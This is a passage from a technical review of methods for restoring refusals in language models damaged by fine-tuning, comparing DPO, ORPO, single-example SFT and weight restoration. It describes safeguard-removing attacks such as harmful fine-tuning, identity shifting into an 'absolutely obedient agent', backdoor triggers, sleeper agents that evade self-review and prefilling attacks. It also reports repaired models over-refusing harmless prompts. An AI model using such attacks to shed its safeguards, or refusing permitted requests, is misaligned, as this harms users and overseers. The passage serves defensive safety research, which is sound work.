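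Zhang and colleagues attribute safe-rlhf's advantage to its larger size and wider coverage (19 categories of harm, against 10 in hh-rlhf). Size and coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller hh-rlhf was enough for DPO to undo AdaLoRA damage, and the reversed set, which worked best, was smaller still. The content of the pairs probably matters more. The public sets only rank answers, so both answers in a pair may be harmful. Every pair in the reversed set has an explicit refusal and a plainly harmful answer, the kind of contrast that worked best for Razin and colleagues.

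A defender can rarely use the reversed set. A deployer usually doesn't know what data damaged the model, and someone who deliberately removed the model's refusals has no reason to publish the data they used. Benign fine-tuning data contains no harmful answers to reverse. A provider has the customer's data, but if it can find the harmful samples well enough to write refusals for them, it can also delete them and retrain from the original model.

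The sharp contrast is easier to reproduce than the data, since developers can pair the damaged model's harmful answers with clear refusals. No experiment separates the effect of this contrast from the benefit of reusing the questions that damaged the model. Running the same repair with new questions from the same 13 categories would separate the two.

### What to watch during a repair

The loss and the gap between chosen and rejected answers can look normal throughout a failing run. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, compared three DPO-based methods that all ended with a gap of about 27. Under standard DPO, the probability of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. This fall was not visible from the gap alone.

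It is therefore worth recording the absolute log-probabilities of a fixed set of refusals on prompts outside the training data. In a damaged model, these start low and should rise during preference training. A fall is a reason to pause and investigate, but it doesn't prove that safety is getting worse. In the filtered runs by Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of the chosen refusals fell by 46 nats in Gemma and 28 in Llama, even though the models refused more often. Per-token values help interpret a fall, because one confined to a few words may only mean that the model now phrases its refusals differently.

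These measurements should come from the version of the model that will be deployed. Yuan trained with QLoRA, which compresses the base model, and measured a gap up to 3.4 times as large during training as on the uncompressed model.

Divergence from the reference model is harder to interpret during safety repair than during ordinary training. If the reference is the damaged model, the repaired model should diverge from it on dangerous prompts. A sudden jump in divergence is therefore a better warning sign than a high level, as is a rise on harmless prompts, where the repair should change little.

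The most direct check is to measure the attack success rate at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and read some of the answers. *Suan* found that at β = 0.01, DPO damaged Llama 3.1's answers so badly that the attack success rate was not a useful measure of safety. This limits how far one can lower β to compensate for a damaged reference model.

Scoring rules can also make a model look worse than it is. At one checkpoint, accuracy on Yuan's extraction task appeared to have fallen to 62%, but it was 99% once the scorer accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer. A safety test that searches for stock refusal phrases could similarly miss refusals that a repaired model words differently.

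One run is not enough to judge a method. Over three runs of plain DPO on the same Llama model, the log-probability of the chosen refusals fell by 48 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 22. With filtered data the standard deviation was under 3, so better pairs also made the outcome more predictable. The single runs by Zhang and colleagues don't show how reliably DPO succeeds or fails. A deployer will release only one model, and that model needs its own test even if models from other runs did well.

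## Are preference pairs needed, or do a few safe examples suffice?

A damaged model can learn to refuse plain dangerous requests again without any preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ten explicit refusals, or even one, has brought attack success rates down to the original level or below. SFT did less well in the main comparison of DPO and ORPO, probably because its training answers there were often not refusals. The studies that used so few refusals did not test DPO on the same damaged models, so they don't show whether preference pairs would improve the results further.

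### One refusal and ten updates

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired several damaged chat models by training each on a single exchange. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the main comparison.) In the exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant apologizes, declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Training made ten passes over this example, so each model was updated only ten times.

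They damaged the models in several ways. The simplest was to train on 100 harmful questions and answers. Identity shifting trained the model on 100 ordinary instructions, with answers in which it calls itself an absolutely obedient agent. The backdoor data taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger. In the poisoned version, the harmful data included the repair question, with an answer that recommended bribery and hackers. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on 330 dangerous requests before and after the repair.

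| Damage | Llama 3.1 8B (originally 1.5) | Mistral 7B (originally 23.6) | Qwen 2.5 7B (originally 12.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |
| Identity shifting | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Backdoor, tested with the trigger | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
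| Poisoned repair question | 95.8 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 100.0 → 10.3 |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

The final scores hardly depend on the kind or amount of damage. The repair also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is probably much larger than the models in most repair studies. Zhang, He and colleagues used ten examples there, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, and the rate fell from 96.4% to 0%.

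All the repaired models in the table ended below their original rates, so they may have become too cautious. The repaired Llama's answer to a request about pipe bombs hints at this. It declined in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", almost the closing words of the training example, whereas the original model had explained the legal and physical dangers. A model that has learned a stock reply might also give it to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models were not refusing everything, since their scores on the customers' tasks hardly changed, but the study includes no benchmark for over-refusal. It also lacks jailbreak prompts and prefilling attacks. The scenarios it describes as adversarial are ways of damaging the model, and the test requests were plain apart from the backdoor trigger.

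The experiment also lacks a control in which the single example is harmless, such as a short exchange about cooking. That example would presumably restore far fewer refusals, but ordinary instructions alone restored many in models that had lost them through weight editing. The control would take a few minutes of computing time.

### Does it matter which refusal?

The candidates were 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal written by Llama 2. Zhang, He and colleagues wanted an example that would make the model behave like the original on harmful prompts and like the customized model on the customer's task. They therefore looked for the selection w that minimizes

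KL(original, repaired) on harmful prompts + KL(customized, repaired) on task prompts + λ‖w‖²

Here w is a list of zeros and ones that marks the chosen examples, and the repaired model is the customized model after SFT on those examples. The problem is bi-level because evaluating a selection requires first training the model on it. When the number of examples is fixed, the last term is constant, so it affects the choice only if the problem is relaxed to let w contain fractions.

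This search requires the original model, harmful prompts and samples of the customer's task. A provider has all of these, but a deployer may not. The choice of refusal seems to matter less than the elaborate procedure suggests. On a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, each of three refusals of vaguely harmful requests, such as how to cause damage, brought the rate to 0.3% or less. Refusals of more specific requests left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

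The example also doesn't have to be a clear refusal. From 10,000 samples of a public Anthropic data set, the search selected an exchange in which a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. This example brought Llama 3.1 to 0% and Mistral to 19.6%. Perhaps the model only has to learn not to begin a helpful answer.

### Why might so little training be enough?

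Zhang, He and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, which for each weight matrix is itself a matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions ordered by strength. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths, the share of the gradient in the k strongest directions is

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σᵢ²)

The refusal gradient in Llama 3.1 is "low-rank", meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of it. The 20 strongest, out of thousands, hold 92% of the total. Those directions also overlap heavily with the average gradient over the full candidate set, with a score of 0.88 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.94 for Qwen. If most refusals push the model in nearly the same direction, training on one can substitute for training on the rest.

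The first half of this argument is weak. In a linear layer, each token of an example contributes one direction to the gradient, so a short example's gradient can't have many directions, whatever the topic. Zhang, He and colleagues give no comparable figures for examples unrelated to safety. The overlap is more informative, but it also needs a comparison with unrelated examples, because short answers of any kind may share directions.

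A better test is to edit a damaged model directly with the strongest directions. About 20 were enough to restore refusals according to the main text, but the appendix gives the number as 50. On a damaged Llama 2, edits below 0.8 times the standard strength left many harmful answers, while edits above 1.2 times with the same directions made the model start refusing harmless requests and do worse on its task. The study doesn't discuss over-refusal anywhere else.

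The study also contains a theorem about speed. If the loss curves sharply in only about r directions, and the slope stays steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the number of updates needed grows in proportion to

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(starting excess loss ÷ target excess loss)

where ℓ limits the curvature and μ measures the steepness. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten passes. But the theorem concerns only how fast the model learns its training example. It doesn't explain why learning to refuse one request makes the model refuse hundreds of others, which is the surprising part.

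### The refusal signal survives but loses

A more convincing explanation is that the damaged model still has most of what it needs to refuse. Guo and colleagues looked for this in a Llama 3.1 model with extra safety training, before and after 100 benign samples had broken its refusals. With the logit lens, they scored possible first words of the answer at each layer and calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

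In the safe model, the refusal score rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. It also rose in the damaged model, but the compliance score rose earlier and reached a higher value, so the margin (refusal minus compliance) never became positive. Copying the damaged model's final-layer activations into the safe model also turned the safe model's margin negative. The scores were measured only on harmful prompts. If the refusal score also rises on harmless prompts, its rise is weak evidence that the model has recognized danger.

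A small change in such a margin can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer are the only two possible openings, and the refusal trails by 2. The model then refuses σ(−2), or 12%, of the time. Raising the margin by 4 increases this to 88%. SFT on refusals suits this change well because its push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push stays strong until the refusal's opening words are likely. DPO's push can fade much earlier if the damaged model is the reference.

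The recovery experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 after training on 100 benign samples had weakened their safety. After 5,000 benign samples, 50 safety examples were enough. At the reported settings of eight examples per batch and five passes over the data, ten examples again amount to ten updates.

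These conditions favoured recovery. The damage came from benign fine-tuning, and the detailed recovery results are for models that had received extra training on 256 or about 10,000 explicit refusals beforehand. Ten more examples may have restored refusal behaviour that the model had only just learned. The single-refusal experiments, by contrast, repaired standard chat models after harmful fine-tuning.

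Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without any training, by making the damaged model begin its answer with "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge of safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. This is only partly convincing, because almost any language model would tend to continue an apology with a refusal. The stronger evidence is that the phrase worked much better after more safety training, so some effect of that training had survived the damage.

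Their broader theory is that refusal depends on a few sensitive weights near the output. They estimated how sharply the probability of refusing responds to changes in the weights. After 100 benign samples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the equivalent figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But part of the increase comes from the measure itself, which is based on the gradients of refusals. These gradients grow whenever refusals become less likely, so a model that has stopped refusing will look more sensitive for that reason alone. It is harder to explain in this way why the sensitivity is concentrated in the last layers.

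### Refusals and merely safer answers

In the main comparison, the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 scored 41% to 46% after SFT with LoRA on 950 public examples, compared with 35% for the original model. Some of the gap between these scores and the score of 0% comes from using different tests, but that can't explain why SFT also made an undamaged Gemma less safe.

Gong and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they used the same Llama 2 model as Zhang, He and colleagues. LoRA training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 2% to 86%, and further training on 1,000 safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF lowered it only to 66%. In Zhang, He and colleagues' experiment, training a similarly damaged Llama 2 on one refusal lowered the rate from 95.2% to 0%.

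Their six SFT repairs of Llama 2 also ended close together, between 61% and 67%, although the damaged models started anywhere from 10% to 90%. One model that started at 42% got worse. ORPO and SFT showed the same pattern in the main comparison, probably because they faithfully copied poor answers.

An answer can be safe without being a refusal. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, a safe answer might explain how to find a locksmith. Training on many such replies teaches the model to engage with suspicious questions, and it may then answer worse ones less carefully. Training on explicit refusals teaches it to decline suspicious questions from the first words of a reply.

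The source of the questions doesn't seem to be the problem. For their safety training, Guo and colleagues took harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF but had GPT-4o write explicit refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues also searched 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF for a single repair example. The one they found is a refusal to advise on hiding illegal activities, and it brought Llama 3.1 to 0% and Mistral to 14.1%.

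The amount of training also differed, and it may have mattered as much. Ten updates can change whether a model refuses or complies while changing little else. In Gong and colleagues' tests after benign fine-tuning, SFT on 1,000 safe answers pushed Llama 2's accuracy on mathematics problems 14 to 17 points below the original 23%. Training that damages mathematical ability this much may well harm safety too, whatever the training answers contain.

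Whether the fine-tuning was benign or harmful explains less. Guo and colleagues repaired only damage from benign fine-tuning, which is usually milder, but a single refusal example also worked after harmful fine-tuning.

Explicit refusals may not be enough to restore safety. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested SFT on harmful questions with refusals, drawn either from the same source as the damaging data or from a different one. This reduced harmful answers "to some extent", but less than the paper's own method, which restores original weights. Whether a few refusals suffice may therefore depend on settings such as the learning rate.

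On balance, these results suggest that SFT fell short in the main comparison because of its data, not because imitation is inherently superficial. Training the damaged Llama 3.1 models from that comparison on explicit refusals to the same 950 questions could test this. If SFT then reached the original 35% even after LoRA damage, where DPO had no effect, the case for preference pairs would be much weaker.

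### Two warnings from emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. In early demonstrations in 2025, models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. This problem differs from a model no longer refusing harmful requests, but researchers have tried to repair both in similar ways.

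In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular points during each stage, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Misaligned answers became common after the first round of risky advice and dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. The second round of risky advice then had almost no effect.

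The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the repaired model lost its immunity to risky advice, which could misalign it again. They also claim in their abstract that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared, but the model still realigned in the matched runs, so the experiments mainly support the narrower claim about immunity.

Either way, a superficial feature of the data had produced an impressive result. Refusals and harmful answers also differ in length, though in the opposite direction, and the experiments with one or ten refusals did not control for this, so a model might partly be learning to answer briefly. However, the risky advice hardly changed how the Qwen model responded to openly harmful requests, so its refusals had stayed mostly intact. The study is a reason to run better controls, but it isn't evidence that repairs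 with a few refusals fail.

The other warning concerns negative examples. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on coding tasks while trying to keep it from becoming misaligned. A frozen copy of the model reviewed its answers by asking whether they were ethical. Each answer that failed the review became the rejected half of a preference pair, with an ethical alternative as the chosen half. The total loss was

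L = SFT loss on the coding task + 0.1 · DPO loss on these pairs

A larger model rated the answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment, on a scale up to 100. The protected model averaged 91 over five runs, and the unprotected one scored 85. Kolář also reports that steering with SFT alone, without negative examples, did not work, but in only one sentence and without figures.

Negative examples may well matter more in that setting than in a repair, because the protective examples had to counteract training that was still pushing the model towards bad behaviour. By the time a repair begins, the damaging training has stopped. Kolář also applied the method with DPO to checkpoints that were already misaligned to various degrees, and all of them recovered. But there are no results for SFT alone on those checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the negative examples were necessary.

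The self-review found nothing wrong with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, until the trigger had activated the bad behaviour. Only then could training correct it. A repair that builds its pairs from the model's visible mistakes can't correct mistakes that stay hidden. The single refusal did remove a backdoor without the trigger, but that backdoor controlled compliance with harmful requests, which the refusal addressed directly.

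### Restoring weights or representations

Some repairs use no safe answers at all and instead make parts of the damaged model match the original. The method by Yang and colleagues puts back a small share of the original weights. They feed 256 harmful prompts to both models and average the internal activations at a layer two thirds of the way through. This average is the model's "harmful direction". The repair then goes as follows:

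1. Measure how far the damaged model's harmful direction has turned away from the original's.
2. Find the weights for which moving back towards the original value would reduce that difference.
3. Reset the most influential 0.2% of weights to their original values.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if performance on the customer's task drops by more than 5%.

This reduced the average rate of harmful answers across 125 fine-tuned models from 33.25% to 1.74%, and lowered performance on the customers' tasks by about 2.9%. It also worked after training on 100 purely harmful samples, reducing the average rate on one test from 69% to 1.3%.

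In the representation-matching repair by Gong and colleagues, ordinary training determines which weights change. The repair reduced the attack success rate on a damaged Llama 3 8B from 86% to its original 6%, but it was less reliable on other models. The rate on one harmfully fine-tuned Llama 2 stayed 24 percentage points above its original level, and SFT did slightly better than the repair on Mistral.

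The success of weight restoration is hard to reconcile with the theory that harmful fine-tuning breaks refusals at the output. Yang and colleagues restore refusals without changing the last third of the layers, whereas Guo and colleagues locate the fault mainly in the final layer. Both can be right if the output depends on the relative strength of the signals for refusal and compliance, because a stronger refusal signal from earlier layers could produce a refusal even if the last layers still favour compliance. The damage may also have been in different places, since Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with QLoRA for a single pass, while Guo and colleagues studied a fully fine-tuned model.

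Zhang, He and colleagues compared weight restoration with training on their single refusal, using a Llama 2 model whose attack success rate was 15.4% after benign training on database queries. Weight restoration lowered the rate to 2.1% in 1.33 hours of computing time, and the refusal lowered it to 0% in about a minute. They ran the competing method themselves, and the damage was mild, so the comparison doesn't show which is better after harmful fine-tuning. But restoring weights or representations requires the original model, and a deployer who has only the damaged one can still write ten refusals.

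## What does restored safety cost in usefulness?

A repair can lower a model's general ability, weaken the skill a customer trained it for, or make it refuse harmless questions. In the main comparison, DPO restored the most safety on average, but with safe-rlhf data it also lowered Llama 3.1's general benchmark scores the most. Some of that loss may come from badly formatted answers. Training on a single refusal left customers' task scores almost unchanged. No one seems to have measured how often models refuse harmless questions after a DPO, ORPO or KTO repair.

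### General ability

Zhang and colleagues averaged scores on MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics), BoolQ (reading) and PIQA (physical common sense). The original Llama 3.1 averaged 76.4 and the original Gemma 2 averaged 77.6. The table shows how many points each repair added or removed, averaged over the six damaged versions of each model. The first four rows are types of SFT.

| Repair | Llama, safe-rlhf | Llama, hh-rlhf | Gemma, safe-rlhf | Gemma, hh-rlhf |
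|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −2.5 | −14.3 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| QLoRA | −1.9 | −6.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.0 | −3.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| IA3 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| DPO | −7.9 | −5.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| ORPO | −5.5 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 |

With safe-rlhf, DPO lowered the score of every damaged Llama by 4.0 to 11.9 points. ORPO's losses ranged from 3.2 to 8.4 points. Gemma was much more stable, and its largest single loss was 6.1 points.

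Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO harms utility most, but that holds only for safe-rlhf. With hh-rlhf, SFT with LoRA reduced Llama's utility more than twice as much as DPO did. The hh-rlhf set is about half the size of safe-rlhf, so the extra drop in utility can't come from more training. Its answers are chat replies, and SFT probably taught the model to imitate their style even where a test required a one-word answer.

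The table shows each loss relative to the damaged model, so it leaves out the utility already lost to harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA had lowered Llama's average to 67.7, and DPO then lowered it to 55.9, about 20 points below the original, without making the model any safer. Restoring safety does not always reduce utility, though. On the Gemma version that ORPO had damaged, DPO halved the share of unsafe answers and the average rose by 2.1 points.

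Small differences in these scores mean little. Every GSM8K score that Zhang and colleagues list for the original and damaged models is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that they used only 64 problems. With so few problems, chance can easily shift a score near 75% by five points and the four-test average by more than one point. DPO's losses on Llama are too large and consistent to be explained by chance.

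### When a wrong answer is only in the wrong format

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A program marks the answers, which must be in the format the prompt requested. If the right answer is "yes" and the model replies with a friendly paragraph that agrees without using that word, the program may find no answer and count an error.

After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama's BoolQ score fell from 85.2 to 66.1, and 21.6% of its answers were in the wrong format. If those answers all scored zero, the model got 84% of the rest right (66.1 out of 78.4). That is almost its original accuracy, so it may have understood the passages as well as before. BoolQ accounts for just over half of the fall in this model's average score. Its scores on the other three tests each fell by about five or six points, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of format errors for those.

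The largest loss in the study came from using SFT with LoRA and hh-rlhf to repair the version damaged with IA3, which lowered its average score on the four tests from 77.52 to 55.78. That is a total loss of 87 points, more than the model had scored on any one test, so its scores must have fallen on at least two. Zhang and colleagues again attribute the loss to a weaker ability to follow instructions, but they counted format errors only in damaged models, not repaired ones.

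DPO's losses are reported without an explanation. Refusals could account for some of them, since an overcautious model that declines an MMLU question about viruses or criminal law gets no credit for it.

Sorting the failed answers into misformatted, refused and wrong ones would show what needs fixing. A few examples of the required format might correct the formatting errors, while lost knowledge would call for safety training that changes the model less. Formatting errors alone still make the model less useful if the customer's software has to read its output.

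### The skill the customer paid for

The main comparison doesn't show whether a skill that a customer had trained into a model would survive the restoration of safety. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on dangerous questions, so the models had no special skill to lose.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested whether repair with a single refusal lowers a model's performance on the task it was fine-tuned for. They trained three models on each of three tasks (writing database queries in SQL, solving mathematics problems and summarizing dialogues), with and without 100 harmful examples in the data. Training on queries raised Llama 3.1's score from 26.4 to 98.3, and the score was still 98.3 after the repair. Across all 18 combinations of model and data, no task score fell by more than 0.3 points.

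The mathematics results are the most convincing because they measure how many answers were correct. Queries and summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A query with one wrong column name would score almost full marks and still fail when run.

Larger repairs reduce usefulness more. When Zhang, He and colleagues added more safety examples, safety hardly improved and query scores dropped noticeably. They made ten passes over the data each time, so more examples probably also meant more updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Gong and colleagues also saw mathematical accuracy fall after SFT on 1,000 safe answers.

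Methods that edit weights also reduce the model's skill somewhat. On a Llama 2 model that scored 99.4 on queries, removing the weights that seemed harmful lowered the score to 92.5, while restoring some original weights instead lowered it to 96.8. The single refusal left the score at 99.4.

There are no comparable figures for a DPO, ORPO or KTO repair of a customized model. A provider can measure the effect on usefulness itself by holding back part of the customer's data for testing.

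### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal can appear when a repair raises a model's tendency to refuse by more than harmful fine-tuning lowered it. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and its margin is the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. The original model has a margin of +3 on a dangerous request, which it refuses 95% of the time, and −3 on a harmless request that sounds dangerous, which it refuses 5% of the time.

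Harmful fine-tuning lowers the refusal margins for dangerous and harmless requests by 5 each. A repair that raises both by 5 restores the original behaviour, in which the model refuses about 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. A repair that raises both by 9 gives margins of +7 and +1, so the model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests but also 73% of harmless ones. A real repair wouldn't raise both margins equally, but the model can't learn to tell the two kinds of request apart from training data that contain only dangerous ones.

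The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base models (which have had only pre-training) for safety and then tested them on the harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused. Reasoning SFT trains the model to write out why a request is safe or harmful before it answers.

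| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning SFT | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

All three models refused fewer harmless prompts after ORPO than after SFT, and they also answered fewer harmful ones. However, they still refused about a third of harmless prompts after ORPO, which would annoy most users. The training data may explain part of the difference, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and SFT used a different mix of 20,000. The study also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which may explain why an untrained Qwen appears to refuse 17% of harmless prompts.

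SFT on refusals doesn't always reduce usefulness so much. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that, right after SFT on fixed refusals, a model refused only 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 76.0% of its unsafe ones. GPT-4o classified the answers, so polite refusals without the usual phrases counted too.

The evidence on whether DPO makes models refuse more harmless prompts is mixed. In the Hausa experiments of *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, adding DPO after SFT on the smaller data set cut refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 11.0%. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also applied DPO after SFT, but the model overfitted when the preference pairs were chosen by ordinary sampling. Its safety score reached 100%, while its accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.8%. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO had the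 lowest attack success rate in most settings, but its effect on over-refusal depended on the model.

None of these studies repaired a damaged model. The DPO repairs that cut Llama's unsafety score from 76% to zero resemble the overfitted case more than the Hausa one, so anyone who gets such a score should run XSTest before treating the repair as a success.

### Models that reason before they answer

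Restoring safety can reduce usefulness more in reasoning models because it can shorten or disrupt the steps they write before answering. No one seems to have compared preference optimization methods on a reasoning model that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, so the available evidence comes from ordinary safety training.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) trained reasoning models on three sets of safety data. STAR-1 left reasoning about as good as before, while the other two sets caused noticeable losses, especially on the hardest mathematics tests. A poor match between the data and the model could explain these losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding more standard safety data moved the model further from its starting point and lowered its reasoning scores. Adapting the data to resemble the model's own output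 preserved more reasoning ability, with similar or better safety. A deployer could similarly have the damaged model rephrase safe answers, as long as someone checks that the rephrased answers are still safe.

A reasoning model can write harmful steps and then refuse in its final answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately and trains on ranked lists of responses with a variant of DPO. It adds a term called utility anchoring, which is meant to preserve usefulness. The method made both the reasoning and the final answers safer on three models without a substantial loss of reasoning ability.

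### Harmless examples and a lighter repair

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to include harmless requests in the repair data. For DPO and ORPO, the chosen answer is then a helpful reply and the rejected one is a refusal. For KTO, the refusal can be labeled undesirable. These examples lower the model's preference for refusing over complying on harmless requests, while the rest of the repair data raises it on dangerous ones.

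Including ordinary tasks in the training data may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. Four fifths of the SFT data that Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used were ordinary instructions, and their models still refused between 36% and 62% of the XSTest prompts. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the borderline examples in Llama 3.1's original safety training, should help more, since the model has to learn to tell them apart from harmful ones. Ordinary tasks are still useful for preserving the skill the customer fine-tuned the model for.

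Running SFT before DPO can preserve text quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a small add-on to make an older model behave like a safer one. SFT alone produced fluent answers but added little safety, while DPO alone added more safety but made the text worse. SFT followed by DPO produced answers that were both fluent and safer. A provider could repair a harmfully fine-tuned model the same way, using the original model's answers as the chosen ones.

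Training with fewer updates might also preserve some utility. In the main comparison, five passes over the data with DPO lowered the unsafety scores of four of the six damaged versions of Llama far below the original 35%. Training could have stopped when the scores returned to that level, but Zhang and colleagues report results only for the final models, so the effect on utility is untested.

SafeDPO is less promising for preserving usefulness. It swaps wrongly ordered pairs, which should help restore safety, but according to *BSO* (2026), it also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The margin trains the model to prefer the safe answer more strongly, which could add to the over-refusal that *Suan* found with both SafeDPO and plain DPO.

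### A stronger tie to the reference model

Wachi and colleagues worked out what safety training should ideally do to a model that is already helpful. If h(y) is the probability that the helpful model gives to answer y, and g(y) is a safety score, the ideal result is

π*(y) = h(y) · exp( (λ/β) · g(y) ) / Y

This is the formula behind DPO again, with the helpful model as the reference and Y in place of Z. λ is the weight on safety, so β/λ takes the place of β in ordinary DPO. If every answer to a harmless question is equally safe, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. In theory, then, safety training doesn't change the probabilities of those answers.

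Raters may score a refusal as slightly safer than a helpful answer. Suppose the difference is 0.3 and β/λ is 0.1. The odds of a refusal then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so a model that had refused a harmless question 2% of the time would now refuse it 29% of the time. Raising β/λ to 0.5 would keep the refusal rate below 4%.

A stronger tie to the damaged model also weakens the repair. Suppose the damaged model refuses a dangerous question only 5% of the time, and a refusal scores 1 point higher on safety than the harmful answer. The repaired model would refuse more than 99.9% of the time with a weak tie (β/λ = 0.1), but only 28% of the time with a stronger one (β/λ = 0.5). Correcting the scores on harmless questions is therefore better than strengthening the tie on all questions.

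By varying β/λ on a model that had not been harmfully fine-tuned, Wachi and colleagues could trade helpfulness against harmlessness fairly smoothly. Using DPO in both stages improved safety substantially and reduced helpfulness slightly.

### Averaging the weights

Wachi and colleagues also found a way to adjust the balance after training. They deliberately trained a model too strongly for safety, then averaged its weights with those of the model from before that step:

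W = q · W(after) + (1 − q) · W(before)

Setting q to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave a range of compromises between helpfulness and safety without further training. These were better than the compromises from averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts, so the test was fairly small.

A LoRA repair can be scaled in seconds by multiplying its correction by a factor q. A provider could try several values and keep the smallest one that brings the attack success rate back to the original level. Because the repair starts from the damaged model, too small a q would bring the harmful answers back. But where DPO has made the model more cautious than it was originally, a smaller q may give up some of that caution and recover some utility.

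A related method trains a safety correction separately and adds it to the customer's fine-tuned model. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a correction trained on hh-rlhf at half strength. It also cites earlier work in which adding such a correction to an already compromised model restored much of its safety. The paper found no earlier study that had tested preference optimization, mixing in safety data, and merging weights on the same benchmark for models of one to two billion parameters.

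## Does the restored safety withstand adversarial prompts?

A repaired model can refuse nearly every plain request and still give harmful answers when someone else supplies the first few words of the answer. Researchers have tested at least two kinds of repaired model this way, and the better one still answered harmfully 44.5% of the time, about as often as the original model. Neither repair used DPO, ORPO or KTO, and no one seems to have tested a model repaired with those methods against adversarial prompts. The evidence on DPO comes from ordinary safety training, where models trained with it resisted this kind of attack less well than models given a form of supervised training designed to resist it.

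### Refusals depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 dangerous requests to the chat version of Llama 2, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when they made it begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, so a model can pass a test without adversarial prompts just by learning to start its answers with a refusal.

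Safety training seems to take this shortcut. Qi, Panda and colleagues fed harmful answers to the chat and base versions and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that, which they call shallow safety alignment. They suggest this happens because people who write training answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. They also suggest that because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, once it opens with refusals it almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalize.

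Anyone who runs an open model can exploit this with a prefilling attack. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi, Panda and colleagues prefilled more tokens.

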